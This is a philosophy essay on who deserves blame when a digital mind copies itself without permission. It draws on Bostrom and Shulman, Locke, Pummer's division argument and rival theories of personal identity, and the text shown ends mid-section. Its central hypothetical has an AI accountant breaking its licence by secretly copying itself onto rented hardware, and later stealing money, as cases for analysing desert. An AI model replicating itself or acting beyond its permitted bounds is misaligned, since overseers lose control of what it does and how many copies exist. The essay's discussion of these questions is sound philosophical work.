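# Who is to blame when a digital mind copies itself without permission

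## Copying, creation rules and blame

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Nobody has shown that one exists. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that silicon could support consciousness as well as neurons do, but that it is unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. If there were digital minds that had experiences and acted for reasons, as human adults do, copying one would be about as easy as copying any other program. Bostrom and Shulman expect that societies would need creation rules, meaning limits on who may create digital minds.

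A digital mind could break a creation rule by copying itself. The copy would have all of the offender's memories and intentions, but it would not have existed when the offender decided to copy itself. Philosophers have disputed what makes someone the same person over time since the seventeenth century, and the answer would partly determine whether the copy shares the blame and whether punishing it would mean punishing the offender or a bystander.

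Suppose a digital mind keeps the accounts of a shipping firm. Its licence lets it run, earn money and own things, but forbids it to create other digital minds. It copies itself anyway, onto a computer it rented for the purpose. An inspector finds two minds running and asks each how this happened, and each sincerely replies, "I decided to do this."

### Offender, original and copy

A running program has a complete state at any instant. For a digital mind, that state includes everything it remembers, believes and intends, including its current thought. A snapshot records this state. Anyone who loads the snapshot onto another computer and runs it starts a second run of the mind, which continues from the recorded instant. The second run remembers events that happened before it started. The two runs then take in different information and become less alike.

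The accountant's offence was starting a second run, because snapshots themselves have innocent uses. Bostrom and Shulman want developers to store the full state of the most advanced AI systems whenever they shut an instance down, so that somebody could revive it later. They suggest budgeting perhaps a thousandth of the system's running costs for this.

Three terms distinguish the parties. The offender is the accountant as it was when it broke the rule, while there was still only one of it. The original is the run that carries on at the shipping firm afterwards. The copy is the run on the rented computer. The original may simply be the offender, ten minutes older, and the copy somebody new, but this needs an argument because the two runs have the same memories and character. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) leave the question open in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they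 allow that an exact copy might be a new person or a further instance of the person it came from. The accountant took its snapshot after making its decision, so the copy remembers deciding. An earlier snapshot would change the case.

### Why anyone would restrict copying

The case for creation rules is mostly that societies give out many things per head, so a digital mind can increase its share by copying itself. Suppose a town of 1,000 residents, one of them digital, divides a million dollars equally among them each year, so that each gets $1,000. If the digital resident and its copies double their number ten times, there will be 1,024 of them and 999 other residents. Each share will fall to about $494. The digital resident and its copies will together receive just over half the fund, and they will be able to outvote everyone else.

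Shulman and Bostrom point out that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, provided that the new minds earn enough to pay for their hardware. If these minds shared in a universal basic income, the usual proposal for people whose jobs AI has taken, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. A payment adjusted to need would help humans no more than an equal one, because the money that keeps one human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Bostrom and Shulman add, in the later paper, that an electorate that anyone can enlarge at will must either give up one person, one vote or regulate who enlarges it.

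Another reason is concern for the new minds themselves. A firm that makes digital minds for profit may not feel anything like a parent's sympathy for them, and Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be good enough. They also worry that a mind unusually willing to work on bad terms could copy itself to meet demand until its copies form an exploited underclass. Each copy would have consented in the same sense that the accountant's copy decided.

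Most people would say such rules violated reproductive liberty if they were applied to humans. Shulman and Bostrom answer this objection with a thought experiment. If people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict the rate. They might require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to support the child, or hand out permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, a constitution might make the creator share a single vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that whatever would be fair to humans with these powers may be fair to digital minds that have them.

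I think the argument works for copying on a large scale but is much weaker for a single copy. One extra mind costs the town's fund next to nothing, as one extra child does. The accountant's wrong is closer to a small tax fraud, because it exempts itself from a rule that works only if nearly everyone follows it. Every run of a mind draws a stipend, whether or not a philosopher would count it as a separate person, so legislators must write the rule to count running minds. The accountant then can't excuse itself by claiming that the copy is only more of itself.

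### The child and the copy

The accountant can be compared with a couple who have a baby without the permit that such a scheme requires. The rule was meant to prevent such births and spare everyone else the burden of the baby's upkeep. Yet nobody would blame the baby, which took no part in the decision and knows nothing of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) reports as widely accepted the principle that people are responsible only for their own actions. Parents who are held responsible for what their children do seem to be an exception, but the entry says they are responsible for something they did themselves, such as failing to supervise. The baby can't be held responsible for its parents' actions in this way, because it has done nothing.

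The accountant's copy, like the baby, did not exist when the accountant made the decision, and by that measure it is just as innocent. But while the baby inherits its parents' features and perhaps their debts, the copy inherits the decision. It remembers weighing the licence against the gain, and it still thinks the gain was worth it. If the accountant meant the second run to take a job with a rival firm, the copy is now looking for that job. An inspector who questioned the copy would find the motive and knowledge she would expect to find in a culprit.

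Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for holding the copy responsible. They suggest that related runs of one AI may share rights and responsibilities, because the law holds a person of sixty responsible for what that person did at twenty, and two runs may be far more alike than those two stages of a human life. But their examples are intellectual property and reputation, which plainly different people often share. Partners in a firm share a reputation, but one partner does not go to prison for a murder that another committed, and would not even if the two were very alike.

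### Culpability and the purposes of a sanction

Someone is culpable, or blameworthy, if they did wrong with enough knowledge or intent and without a good excuse. Desert is the further idea that a wrongdoer ought to be made worse off because of the wrong, even if nobody benefits. A person can believe in culpability and reject desert, holding that blame is fitting but that suffering that helps no one is just a loss. Someone who accepts desert has to find the right being to punish, because making an innocent worse off doesn't give the guilty what they deserve.

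Deterrence instead requires a threat that reaches a mind before it acts. If the accountant cares about its future copy as it cares about its own future, a threat to punish the copy may stop it. But a threat against a man's daughter may stop him too, and nobody concludes that she is guilty. So the fact that punishing the copy would deter doesn't settle whether it is just. Such threats may also fail on some minds. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups whose members would gladly sacrifice themselves for a common goal, and suggest that sanctions might have to target the goal or whoever created the members.

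Preventive restrictions are based only on what a being is likely to do next. The copy has the offender's character and lack of respect for the licence, so an official has the same reason to keep both away from spare hardware. Like quarantine, this restriction does not imply guilt.

Sanctions also express condemnation. A court publicly declares that an act was wrong and addresses that declaration to whoever did it. It would be absurd to address it to the baby. The copy would understand the declaration and take it to be about itself, which is some reason to think the copy can properly be condemned, but a person with a false memory of a crime would react in the same way.

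Bostrom and Shulman allow for a measure that requires no finding of blame. They hold that two beings alike in function and experience have the same moral status however they came into existence, so an unlawful copy counts for as much as a lawful one. But they allow that copies from illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds, because this would weaken the incentive to make such copies and limit the damage. The copies still bear the loss, and if they are innocent, somebody owes them a justification for it.

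### Locke and the second claimant

John Locke tied punishment to personal identity in a chapter he added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694. He called "person" "a forensic term", used to assign actions, and the credit or blame for them, to somebody. In his view, consciousness makes a later person the same as an earlier one. If someone can recall a past action with the consciousness he had of it at the time, the action is his, and he is "justly accountable" for it even if he did it a thousand years ago. He does not need to have the same body or soul.

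Locke argued that punishing someone who has no consciousness of the deed would be no different from that person's "being created miserable". He compared it to punishing one twin for what the other did, when the first knew nothing about it. His account therefore excuses the baby but not the accountant's copy, which knows about the offence in the way that the offender did. A sanction imposed in the copy's first minute would make it miserable almost from its creation, but Locke objected to undeserved misery, and by his test the copy inherited the blame along with the memories.

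Locke could not rule out that one thinking being might remember an action that another did and take it for its own. He trusted that God, in his goodness, would not let such an error bring reward or punishment to the wrong party. A mind that copies itself has no such guarantee. On one view, the copy is the victim Locke had in mind, with a vivid but mistaken memory of having done wrong.

Scholars disagree about how much weight Locke gave to the feeling of ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes an "appropriation" reading, on which a person extends back as far as the acts she takes to be her own. Kenneth Winkler, who defends this reading, adds that she does not choose which acts are hers but accepts what consciousness reveals. The copy accepts the offence in the same way. Shelley Weinberg reads Locke as requiring both the experience of having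 done something and an ongoing consciousness that exists as a matter of objective fact. On her reading, the copy's sincerity does not settle whether the offence is its own.

Even the more generous reading fails once there are two claimants. Identity is one-to-one and transitive, so if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Suppose the offender is the same person as the original because the original remembers the offence. The copy remembers it equally well, so the offender is also the same person as the copy. It follows that the original and the copy are the same person. But the inspector can tell one of them a secret that the other never learns, and she can shut one down while the other goes on working, so they are two different persons.

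Thomas Reid had already used transitivity against Locke in 1785. He described an old general who remembers his first campaign but has forgotten a flogging at school, though he still remembered the flogging during that campaign. Defenders of Locke can answer this by letting memories link up in a chain, so that the general is the boy because he remembers being the young officer, who remembered being the boy. This doesn't help with the accountant, because that case has two unbroken chains.

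Locke discussed cases close to copying, but not copying itself. In one, a person's consciousness leaves with a severed little finger, and the rest of the body lives on with a new consciousness of its own, so only the finger can claim the person's past. In another, one consciousness acts in two bodies "by intervals", and Locke counts this as one person. But an original and its copy are awake at the same time, and neither has access to the other's thoughts, so by Locke's own standard they are two persons.

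Some part of the simple theory has to be given up. One could say that only the original is the offender, but then something besides consciousness, such as staying on the same computer, determines who the offender is, and Locke denied that such things matter. One could say that neither is the offender. But if people answer only for what they themselves did, then nobody answers for the offence, and the accountant escapes punishment by committing it. Or one could give up that principle and let someone answer for an act without being identical with the person who did it. The main theories of identity differ on which of these options to accept.

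Philosophers use the term division, or fission, for cases where one person gives rise to two or more later people, each continuous with the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests theories of responsibility on a robber who divides after the theft, leaving two people who both remember it and intend to spend the money. It suggests that most of us would hold both at least partly responsible. But the theft did not create either of them, whereas the accountant's copy exists because of the offence, so a judgement about the robber does not carry over to the copy without further argument.

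## The killer who divides in two

In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a man who murders an old woman because she cut in front of him at the grocery store. Over the next week he comes to see how wrong this was, reforms completely, and starts volunteering at a soup kitchen. Punishing him now would not deter or benefit anyone.

Many people think he still deserves punishment. The philosopher Pummer uses the name Desert for the general belief behind this view. In his version, people who culpably did something very wrong deserve punishment, other things being equal, even after they have repented and become good people. The man's repentance matters because it removes the other reasons for a sanction. Banning him from grocery stores, for example, would protect nobody.

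One day, as he cycles home from the soup kitchen, a drunk driver hits him. The crash destroys his legs and torso and separates the two halves of his brain. Surgeons in this technologically advanced future transplant the left half into a cloned body just like his old one, and the right half into another. Pummer stipulates that either half alone could carry on the man's whole mental life. He calls the person with the left half Lefty and the one with the right half Righty. The hospital sends Lefty to one of the man's two cottages and Righty to the other, a hundred miles away. Each wakes up the next morning remembering and regretting the murder, and the last thing each recalls is a car beginning to swerve.

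If the crash had destroyed the right half, Lefty would have been the killer, and if it had destroyed the left half, Righty would have been. Pummer calls Lefty and Righty the killer's continuers, because each would have been the killer if the other had not existed. Likewise, the accountant's copy is a continuer if the accountant would have survived as the copy had the run at the shipping firm stopped.

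Nearly all theories that define a person by memory and character allow a person to divide, and Pummer thinks many theories that define a person by the body do too. A few rule it out. For example, if people could survive only where most of their brainstem went, at most one of Lefty and Righty could have been the killer. Pummer assumes for the sake of argument that such theories are false.

### The Multiplication Argument

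Pummer combines Desert with two more claims. The first, Irrelevance of Division, is that the total punishment people deserve cannot go up merely because somebody divides. The second, Irrelevance of Others, is that how much punishment a person deserves cannot depend on the mere existence of someone else. He means the second claim to cover Lefty, the man with the left half of the brain, whether or not Lefty is the killer. If Lefty is connected to the murder in exactly the same way in two situations, he deserves the same punishment in both, whatever happened to the right half.

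Suppose that the murder deserves twenty years in prison. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The killer deserves twenty years. This follows from Desert.
2. If only the left half of his brain had survived, Lefty would have been the killer, so Lefty would have deserved twenty years.
3. Righty's existence cannot change what Lefty deserves. Lefty therefore still deserves twenty years when both halves survive.
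4. If only the right half had survived, Righty would have deserved twenty years, and Lefty's existence cannot change that either.
5. So Lefty and Righty each deserve twenty years, which makes forty.
6. Before the crash the total was twenty. The division alone has doubled it, and according to Irrelevance of Division that cannot happen.

The three claims cannot all be true. If division never raises the total punishment deserved, and what Lefty deserves does not depend on Righty, then the killer deserved nothing, because zero is the only sentence that stays the same when doubled. Anyone who keeps Desert must accept either that Righty's survival affects what Lefty deserves or that a traffic accident can raise the punishment a murder calls for from twenty years to forty.

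### Lefty's defence

Lefty's lawyer could appeal to Locke's principle that people answer only for what they themselves did, which Pummer calls Desert Requires Identity. Lefty and Righty are two people, as the accountant's original and copy are, so the killer can't be both of them. If identity depends only on facts about brains and minds, neither man has a better claim to be the killer, so neither is, and both go free. Someone who believes that identity depends on something more, such as a soul, could hold that only one of them is the killer. That man would deserve the whole sentence and the other no punishment, but a court might have no way to tell which man is the killer.

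People who take this line reject Irrelevance of Others, because they think Righty's survival stops Lefty from being the killer. Pummer finds the result hard to believe. Ordinarily there is no good answer to the question "how can I deserve punishment for what someone else did?", but there is an easy answer for Lefty, which is that he is that person's continuer. Only a technicality about the logic of identity prevents him from being the killer, and Pummer thinks something as serious as the punishment for a murder can't depend on that. If a nurse drops the right half of the brain on the way to the operating theatre and it is destroyed, Desert Requires Identity implies that Lefty deserves twenty years in prison. If she catches it in time, the same principle implies that neither Lefty nor Righty deserves any punishment, even though Lefty has the same brain, memories and regrets either way.

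Parfit (1984) had already reached a similar verdict in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, and that identity is just the name for this relation when it holds between one earlier person and one later person. Someone who divides has this relation to two later people, and Parfit thought it absurd to count that as death, since "two does not equal zero". Each resulting person has everything that normally matters, so each can "just as much deserve punishment" for what the original person did. He quoted the philosopher David Wiggins, who wrote that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission".

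Another possible defence is that the killer has already been punished. If he is neither Lefty nor Righty, he no longer exists, which might seem as bad for him as the death penalty. Pummer replies by supposing that the killer had known his brain was about to split, and could have taken a pill that would liquefy the right half as soon as it came loose. According to the identity theorist, the pill would have saved his life. But he would have had no self-interested reason to take it, because Lefty's life would have gone exactly as well without it. Division is at least as good for him as ordinary survival, so it can't count as a punishment.

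Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, keeps Locke's principle, which he calls a platitude of ethical thought. He recognizes that if people could divide whenever they liked, a law that punished only doers would deter no one, because a criminal could escape by dividing. But he defends the metaphysician David Lewis's view that when someone divides, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division. Lefty and Righty would then both have committed the murder, and neither could escape blame by claiming to be someone else.

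Pummer accepts that Lewis's view would reconcile Desert Requires Identity with Irrelevance of Others, but he thinks the main puzzles about desert would remain in different terms. That seems right, because two people who shared a body during one murder would still deserve forty years between them, while a killer who never divides would deserve twenty.

### Twenty years or ten

If Lefty and Righty both deserve punishment, the next question is how much. Parfit asked, without settling it there, whether each should serve twenty years or only ten if a court sentences the malefactor to twenty. Pummer calls the view behind the shorter sentence Divided Desert. On this view, when a person who deserves punishment divides, each resulting person deserves an equal fraction of it. The shares are equal because the resulting people are alike in every respect that matters.

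Divided Desert keeps the total at twenty years and so agrees with Irrelevance of Division. It conflicts with Irrelevance of Others, because Lefty would have deserved twenty years if Righty had died on the operating table. Since the surgeons saved Righty, Lefty deserves only half that on this view, though he did nothing to earn the reduction. Pummer thinks luck can change how much punishment people receive but not how much they deserve. For example, Satan would deserve no less punishment if he found a bunker that made him invulnerable to it. Pummer allows in a note that people who divide might split a debt in this way, since luck can reduce what someone owes.

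A defender of Divided Desert could answer that people already accept that luck affects what someone deserves. Most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the attempt failed only because the gun jammed. But that luck concerns what happened to the victim, whereas Righty's survival has nothing to do with the old woman.

Pummer also considers the reply that Irrelevance of Others was false from the start, because how much Lefty deserves plainly depends on another person, the killer. He answers that it depends on what the killer did and on Lefty's being his continuer, not on the killer's mere existence. Lefty and Righty are not each other's continuers. Each ought to care about the other roughly as he would about a brother or a close friend, and if Lefty commits a new crime after the division, Righty does not deserve more punishment. Pummer applies this even to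 a person who plans before dividing that Lefty will rob a bank. Righty may deserve punishment for the plan, but he deserves the same amount whether or not the robbery takes place.

The remaining option is to drop Irrelevance of Division and accept what Pummer calls Division Multiplies Desert, the view that each person who results from the division deserves as much punishment as the original did. Lefty and Righty each serve twenty years, for a total of forty years for one murder.

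### More punishment without more fault

Pummer expects some people to resist the figure of forty years, even though it may not sound so bad, because they accept what he calls the Fault Restriction, the principle that total deserved punishment cannot increase unless there is more fault, meaning more culpable error of some kind. If the killer had not repented, and Lefty and Righty had each woken up chuckling about the murder, there would arguably have been more fault, because there would have been two vicious people instead of one. Pummer avoids this complication by making the killer repent and by considering only divisions for which nobody is to blame.

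He then repeats the division. Hospitals acquire a machine that can grow a whole brain from a piece of one, so Lefty and Righty each get a complete brain. Drunk drivers then hit them both, splitting both brains. The hospital regrows the four halves, and there are now four people who remember the murder and regret it. After ten rounds there are 1,024. If division multiplies desert, they deserve 20,480 years between them, and more accidents would increase the total without limit. Divided Desert is awkward too, since each of the 1,024 would serve about a week.

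| Rounds of division | People | Total if each deserves 20 years | Each person's sentence if they share 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 | 80 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 years | about 7 days |

Pummer does not regard the large total as a refutation, because he thinks a believer in Desert could reasonably say that the Fault Restriction only seems plausible because people in the real world never divide. Desert Requires Identity loses its appeal in division cases, and the Fault Restriction might too. Ordinary sentencing gives this some support. When three people commit a murder together, a court may give each of them twenty years without the sixty-year total seeming unjust. Each of the 1,024 would also serve no more than the killer would have served if he had got home safely. But each of the three accomplices did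 something wrong, whereas the 1,024 people have only one wrong act among them.

### False memories

Pummer thinks Division Multiplies Desert runs into worse trouble when people fuse. He imagines people whose minds are spread evenly through liquid metal. They can divide like amoebas, and two who are sufficiently alike can flow together into one person. Angela and Barbara come into existence in 2951 and grow up in separate but identical surroundings, so they remain exactly alike. On New Year's Day 3000 they fuse into Carol.

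Suppose first that Angela committed a murder on New Year's Eve while Barbara watched a sunset. Before they fuse, someone uses a machine to make Barbara's mental life feel exactly like Angela's. Barbara now remembers committing the murder and has the same attitude to it as Angela.

Pummer thinks Barbara still deserves no punishment, because her memories have the wrong sort of cause. He can't appeal to the fact that she isn't Angela, since he has already argued that Lefty deserves punishment without being the killer. Angela's mind is like a murderer's because she committed a murder, Lefty's because he is the continuer of someone who did, and Barbara's because somebody used a machine on her. If having the memories and embracing the act as one's own were enough, as Locke's more generous readers might accept, Barbara would be guilty of a murder she didn't commit.

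This matters for the accountant's copy, which also got its memories from a machine. Pummer does not say what makes a cause appropriate, and he declines to commit to the view that psychological continuity is what makes a continuer deserve punishment. He also does not say where the machine gets its details. If it scanned Angela's brain, then Barbara's memories trace back to the murder, just as the copy's trace back to the accountant's decision. The difference would have to be that Barbara had a life of her own, part of which the machine replaced with something false, while the copy had no earlier life to overwrite. So the false-memory case shows that a guilty mind is not enough to deserve punishment without the right history, but it leaves open whether loading a snapshot gives a mind that history.

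### Carol and Dorothy

Pummer begins with Angela and Barbara, two equally guilty people who fuse into one person, Carol. Each should care about what happens to Carol exactly as she would care about her own future. As far as desert goes, punishing Carol is therefore as good as punishing both of them. If each deserved twenty years, Carol deserves twenty, because giving her forty would amount to giving Angela and Barbara forty each.

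So fusion reduces the total, just as division increases it. If a thousand repentant murderers who each deserve twenty years fuse into one person, that person deserves only twenty. Pummer offers another argument for those who accept that division multiplies desert. Imagine that Lefty and Righty fuse a few seconds after they separate. It would be hard to believe that the resulting man deserves anything other than the killer's original twenty years, and he can deserve exactly that only if fusion reduces the total.

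Suppose Barbara is also a murderer. She killed on the spur of the moment and deserves fifteen years in prison. Angela planned her murder and deserves twenty. The machine has given Barbara a false memory of planning, so the two are alike enough to fuse, but for the reason just given Barbara still deserves only fifteen. Any sentence for Carol will be too short for Angela or too long for Barbara.

Pummer looks for guidance in a case without fusion. A court has two prisoners, one who deserves twenty years and one who deserves fifteen, and it must give them the same sentence or release them both. It could choose the average, 17.5 years, or somewhat less if it thought that punishing someone too much was worse than punishing someone too little. Pummer rejects going down to fifteen, because if avoiding excessive punishment always took priority, the slightest risk of it would make nearly all punishment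 unjustified. If the court instead had a million prisoners who deserved twenty years and one who deserved fifteen, the common sentence should surely be higher than it was for two. Pummer calls this principle Numbers Matter and argues that it also holds for fused people. Someone formed from a million premeditating murderers and one impulsive murderer deserves more punishment than Carol does.

Dorothy's history differs from Carol's by a few seconds, in which Angela divides into a million people who all immediately fuse with Barbara. If division multiplies desert, each of the million deserved twenty years, while Barbara deserved fifteen. The simple average is 19.999995 years, so Dorothy should serve about two and a half years more than Carol. Yet both women's histories contain one planned murder and one impulsive murder, and Pummer finds it implausible that Dorothy deserves any more than Carol.

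He supports this with a case in which the million people fuse with one another before they fuse with Barbara. The resulting person, whom he calls Elizabeth, should deserve twenty years, as Angela did. When Elizabeth fuses with Barbara, the new person should deserve what Carol deserves. It is hard to see why it should matter whether Barbara joined the others while they were fusing or a moment later.

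A believer in Desert must therefore deny one of three things: that Dorothy deserves no more than Carol, that numbers matter for fused people, or that division multiplies desert. Pummer calls this the fusion problem and tries two ways out. The first is to say that numbers don't matter when the people being counted all came from one division. But if each of the million really deserves twenty years, there is as much reason to punish each of them as to punish Angela, and a lower sentence for Dorothy would let them off too lightly. The second is to say that division doesn't multiply desert when the people are about to fuse again. But if a court could fit the equivalent of twenty years' punishment into a few seconds, it would have to find out whether the million people were going to fuse later before it could know what they deserved now.

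Pummer concludes that there is some reason to rethink Desert, and perhaps to deny it. He does not think we can avoid this by saying that Desert doesn't apply to people who divide. Lefty would then deserve punishment if Righty had died but not if Righty had lived, and Pummer set out to avoid that kind of dependence on others. He leaves room for weaker beliefs about desert. In *The perfect murder*, Byrd argues that division and fusion also seem to lead to a contradiction if Parfit's relation is what matters for both survival and moral responsibility.

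### One act, many sentences

Curtis (2015), in *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, objects that nobody holds Desert in the form in which Pummer states it. A claim about desert involves a person, a punishment and what the punishment is for, and Pummer leaves out the last of these. This does no harm in daily life, where everyone knows which act is meant, but it matters when there are several acts. If Suzy committed a murder and, the day before, a robbery, she may deserve twenty years for the murder and a further six for the robbery. Curtis therefore restates Desert as the principle that people who culpably commit a wrong deserve punishment for that particular act.

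He then argues that in Pummer's story, Carol and Dorothy each deserve punishment for two murders, one committed by Angela and one by Barbara. The million people Angela briefly became do not add a third murder, so Carol and Dorothy deserve the same punishment. By contrast, someone formed when a million people who had each committed a separate murder fused with Barbara would have a million and one murders to answer for, and would deserve more than Carol. Curtis concludes that the number of people who fuse matters except where the punishment is for only two acts. As worded, this exception is narrower than the reason for it. If three murderers fused after one of them had divided a million times, the extra people would be just as irrelevant, so a better rule would be to count the acts, however many there are.

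Curtis admits that there is an intuition on the other side. In the instant before the fusions, Barbara stands next to a million people who each deserve twenty years, and it seems to make no difference whether they committed one murder or a million between them. He answers that this intuition comes from our world, where nobody divides. Everyone who deserves punishment here deserves it for an act that they alone performed, so we never need to look beyond the present facts to the past. When he sets the histories side by side in a diagram, the intuition fades. This answer is convincing, because what people deserve has always depended on the past, and Pummer's own judgement that Carol and Dorothy are equal also comes from comparing their histories.

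*No reason to doubt desert* (Noonan 2025) proposes a different repair, in which believers in Desert can reject Numbers Matter altogether. Curtis comes close to this in a footnote, where he suspects that the court with a million and one prisoners faces a question of fairness. Each prisoner still deserves what they deserved before, but the court cannot give it to all of them.

Either reply may solve the fusion problem, but neither removes the conflict that the Multiplication Argument exposed. Curtis keeps the principle that division multiplies desert but specifies the act that is being punished, so that Lefty and Righty each deserve twenty years for the murder. The total is still forty years instead of twenty, and Irrelevance of Division is still false. Adding "for the murder" to every line of the Multiplication Argument does not affect any of its steps. Noonan's repair does not affect the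 argument either, because the argument does not use Numbers Matter.

Tying desert to acts makes the conflict easier to see, if anything. All 20,480 years are now for the same murder, so nobody can explain them by saying that 1,024 people must have done a great deal of harm between them. Going further than Curtis and holding that each act warrants a fixed amount of punishment, whoever serves it, would make Irrelevance of Others false instead, because what Lefty deserves would then depend on how many others shared the twenty years, or on whether Righty had already served them. A believer in Desert who follows Curtis has to accept that one act can make any number of people deserve its full punishment.

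Curtis does accept this, and it affects people who never divided. He considers a court that must give one sentence to both Barbara and the people who came from Angela's division, before any of them fuse. He says that if enough people came from the division, the sentence should be higher than if Angela had not divided, because the court now has many people to consider and most of them deserve twenty years. If there were a million of them and the court took a plain average, Barbara, who deserves fifteen years, would serve almost twenty. If Angela had not divided, Barbara would have served 17.5.

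## The duplicated offender under rival theories of identity

Pummer holds that Lefty can deserve punishment without being the killer. Anyone who thinks instead that people deserve punishment only for what they themselves did needs a theory of personal identity to say what a duplicate deserves. Philosophers have proposed several, which give different answers even in a simple case.

Suppose the digital accountant breaks no creation rule but steals $40,000 from the shipping firm. A week later, a technician tests the firm's backups by loading a snapshot of the accountant onto a second computer and forgets to switch it off. The accountant at the firm notices nothing, but two runs now remember the theft. Did the original steal the money? Did the copy steal it too? Is the copy a new person?

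Lefty and Righty had equal claims to be the killer. When software is copied, however, the original keeps running undisturbed, and some theories use this difference to identify it. But the technician could have removed the difference by loading the snapshot onto two new computers and wiping the old one. Data centres also move running programs between machines for reasons such as maintenance, so a verdict that depends on which run stayed on its machine may depend on routine operations.

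### The same body or the same machine

In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Mark Walker uses the name somaticism for the view that a person cannot survive without the same continuing body. He illustrates it with Parfit's Teletransporter. A machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars then builds an exact replica. On a psychological account like Locke's, the traveller has arrived on Mars, whereas somaticism implies that the traveller is dead and the person on Mars is a few minutes old. Walker asked students and friends whether they would step into the machine, and most said no, though he admits the survey was very limited and informal.

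The accountant's computer is the closest thing it has to a body. A somaticist would therefore say that the original stole the money, and that the copy is a new person with a false memory of stealing it.

Walker replies by imagining that aliens have secretly replaced everybody's body each night with an exact duplicate, to protect humans from a lingering radiation. Somaticism implies that, in that case, everyone alive came into existence last night. Walker thinks that most people who learned about the aliens would go on believing that they were years old. The story also makes somaticism awkward for anyone who thinks that only the person who committed a crime deserves punishment, because a man arrested on Tuesday for a murder on Monday would never be the person who committed it.

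Digital minds would face this problem even without aliens. If the data centre moved the accountant to another machine overnight, somaticism would imply that the accountant was innocent the next morning. A somaticist could answer that the accountant's body is the running process, whichever machine it runs on. But after a power cut the firm would restart the accountant from its last saved state, just as the technician did on the second computer, so the restarted accountant would be innocent too.

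### At most one survivor

Psychological accounts avoid these results because they tie identity to the mind instead of the machine, but after the copying, two minds remember the same theft. Gustafsson (2019), in *Non-Branching Personal Persistence*, points out that such accounts need a clause that rules out branching, because otherwise they must allow either that identity is not transitive or that several people can occupy one body. Gustafsson argues that earlier versions of the clause are inadequate and develops a new one.

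Under a simple no-branching condition, neither the original nor the copy stole the money. Both are new people, and the thief ceased to exist when the technician started the second run. This is harder to believe than the same verdict about Lefty and Righty, because the accountant at the firm was halfway through an invoice and nothing inside it changed. If human identity worked like this, a prisoner's friends could free him of guilt by scanning him in his sleep and waking a replica abroad. If the replica died after ten seconds, the exact wording of the condition would determine whether the prisoner became guilty again.

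Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), gives a more natural answer. It identifies an earlier person with whichever later person continues them most closely, provided the continuation is close enough. The original has everything the copy has, and it also stays on the same computer and runs without interruption, so the original is the thief and the copy is a new person. Lefty and Righty continue the killer equally closely, so neither is the killer.

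The drawback is that the copy's innocence depends on whether the original still exists. Suppose the firm discovers the theft and deletes the original at noon. On the simplest version of the theory, the copy then becomes the closest continuer and therefore the thief, although nothing has happened to it and it may not have heard about the deletion. Pummer thought judgements of desert should not depend on somebody else's existence in this way.

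### Souls and simple views

Some philosophers think that neither bodies nor minds, as science could describe them, determine who someone is. Walker points out that, for a dualist who believes in souls, a brain scan would miss much of what matters because it would not capture the soul. Such a dualist could still accept that a computer has a soul, perhaps because God put one there. So the accountant might have a soul, but the technician could not have copied it by copying a file. The copy would either have its own soul, and so be a new person who stole nothing, or have no soul, and perhaps not be a person at all.

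A simple view of personal identity, which need not involve souls, treats a person's identity as a basic fact that doesn't consist in other facts about bodies or memories. Roderick Chisholm, who defended such a view, thought one person could not be both of the people who result from a division. If so, at most one of the two runs is the offender. The original seems the likelier one, but an inspector would see the same evidence if it were the copy.

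### Two thieves, or one thief in two places

David Lewis's view, which Noonan defends, counts both runs as thieves. As Sider (2018) explains in *Asymmetric personal identity*, Lewis takes a person to be a series of momentary stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, there were two accountants all along, both stole the money, and the copy is as old as the original.

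On Lewis's account, "I" is ambiguous before the copying. If the accountant had said "I will still be at the firm next month", the sentence would have been true of one of the two people who spoke it and false of the other, and so neither true nor false. "I stole the money" is true of both. A drawback is that the number of thieves depends on whether the technician made the copy a week after the theft. If he had not, there would have been only one, so a detective who solved the case the morning after the theft could not have known how many thieves there were.

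In *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), Michael Cerullo argues that a person continues wherever their psychological structure does, even in more than one later self. On this theory there was only one accountant, with no hidden second person, and that accountant continues both at the firm and on the second computer. Again, both runs stole the money and neither is new. William Bauer attacked this kind of theory in *Against Branching Identity* (2017). The theory's main difficulty, which also defeated Locke's simpler account, is that a single person would both know and not know the inspector's secret. A defender has to accept this, give up the transitivity of identity, or explain in what other sense the two runs are one person.

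### Walker's types and tokens

Walker tries to supply that other sense in a later paper, *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), where he argues from morality to metaphysics. He notes that many philosophers, perhaps most, rule out division with some form of no-branching condition. He argues that there are good moral reasons to think any such account deeply problematic, especially for theories of criminal punishment.

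If branching ends a person's existence, then once the prisoner's friends scan him and create a replica, nobody is left who committed his crime. Division would then be an escape from responsibility, which Wiggins thought it could scarcely be. Neither the prisoner nor his replica has done anything to earn this escape, and the victim's family would reasonably ask why the replica's existence should affect the prisoner's guilt.

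Walker's solution uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The sentence "the dog chased the cat" contains five word tokens, which are particular marks on the page, but four word types, because "the" appears twice. There is nothing mysterious about the same word being in two places.

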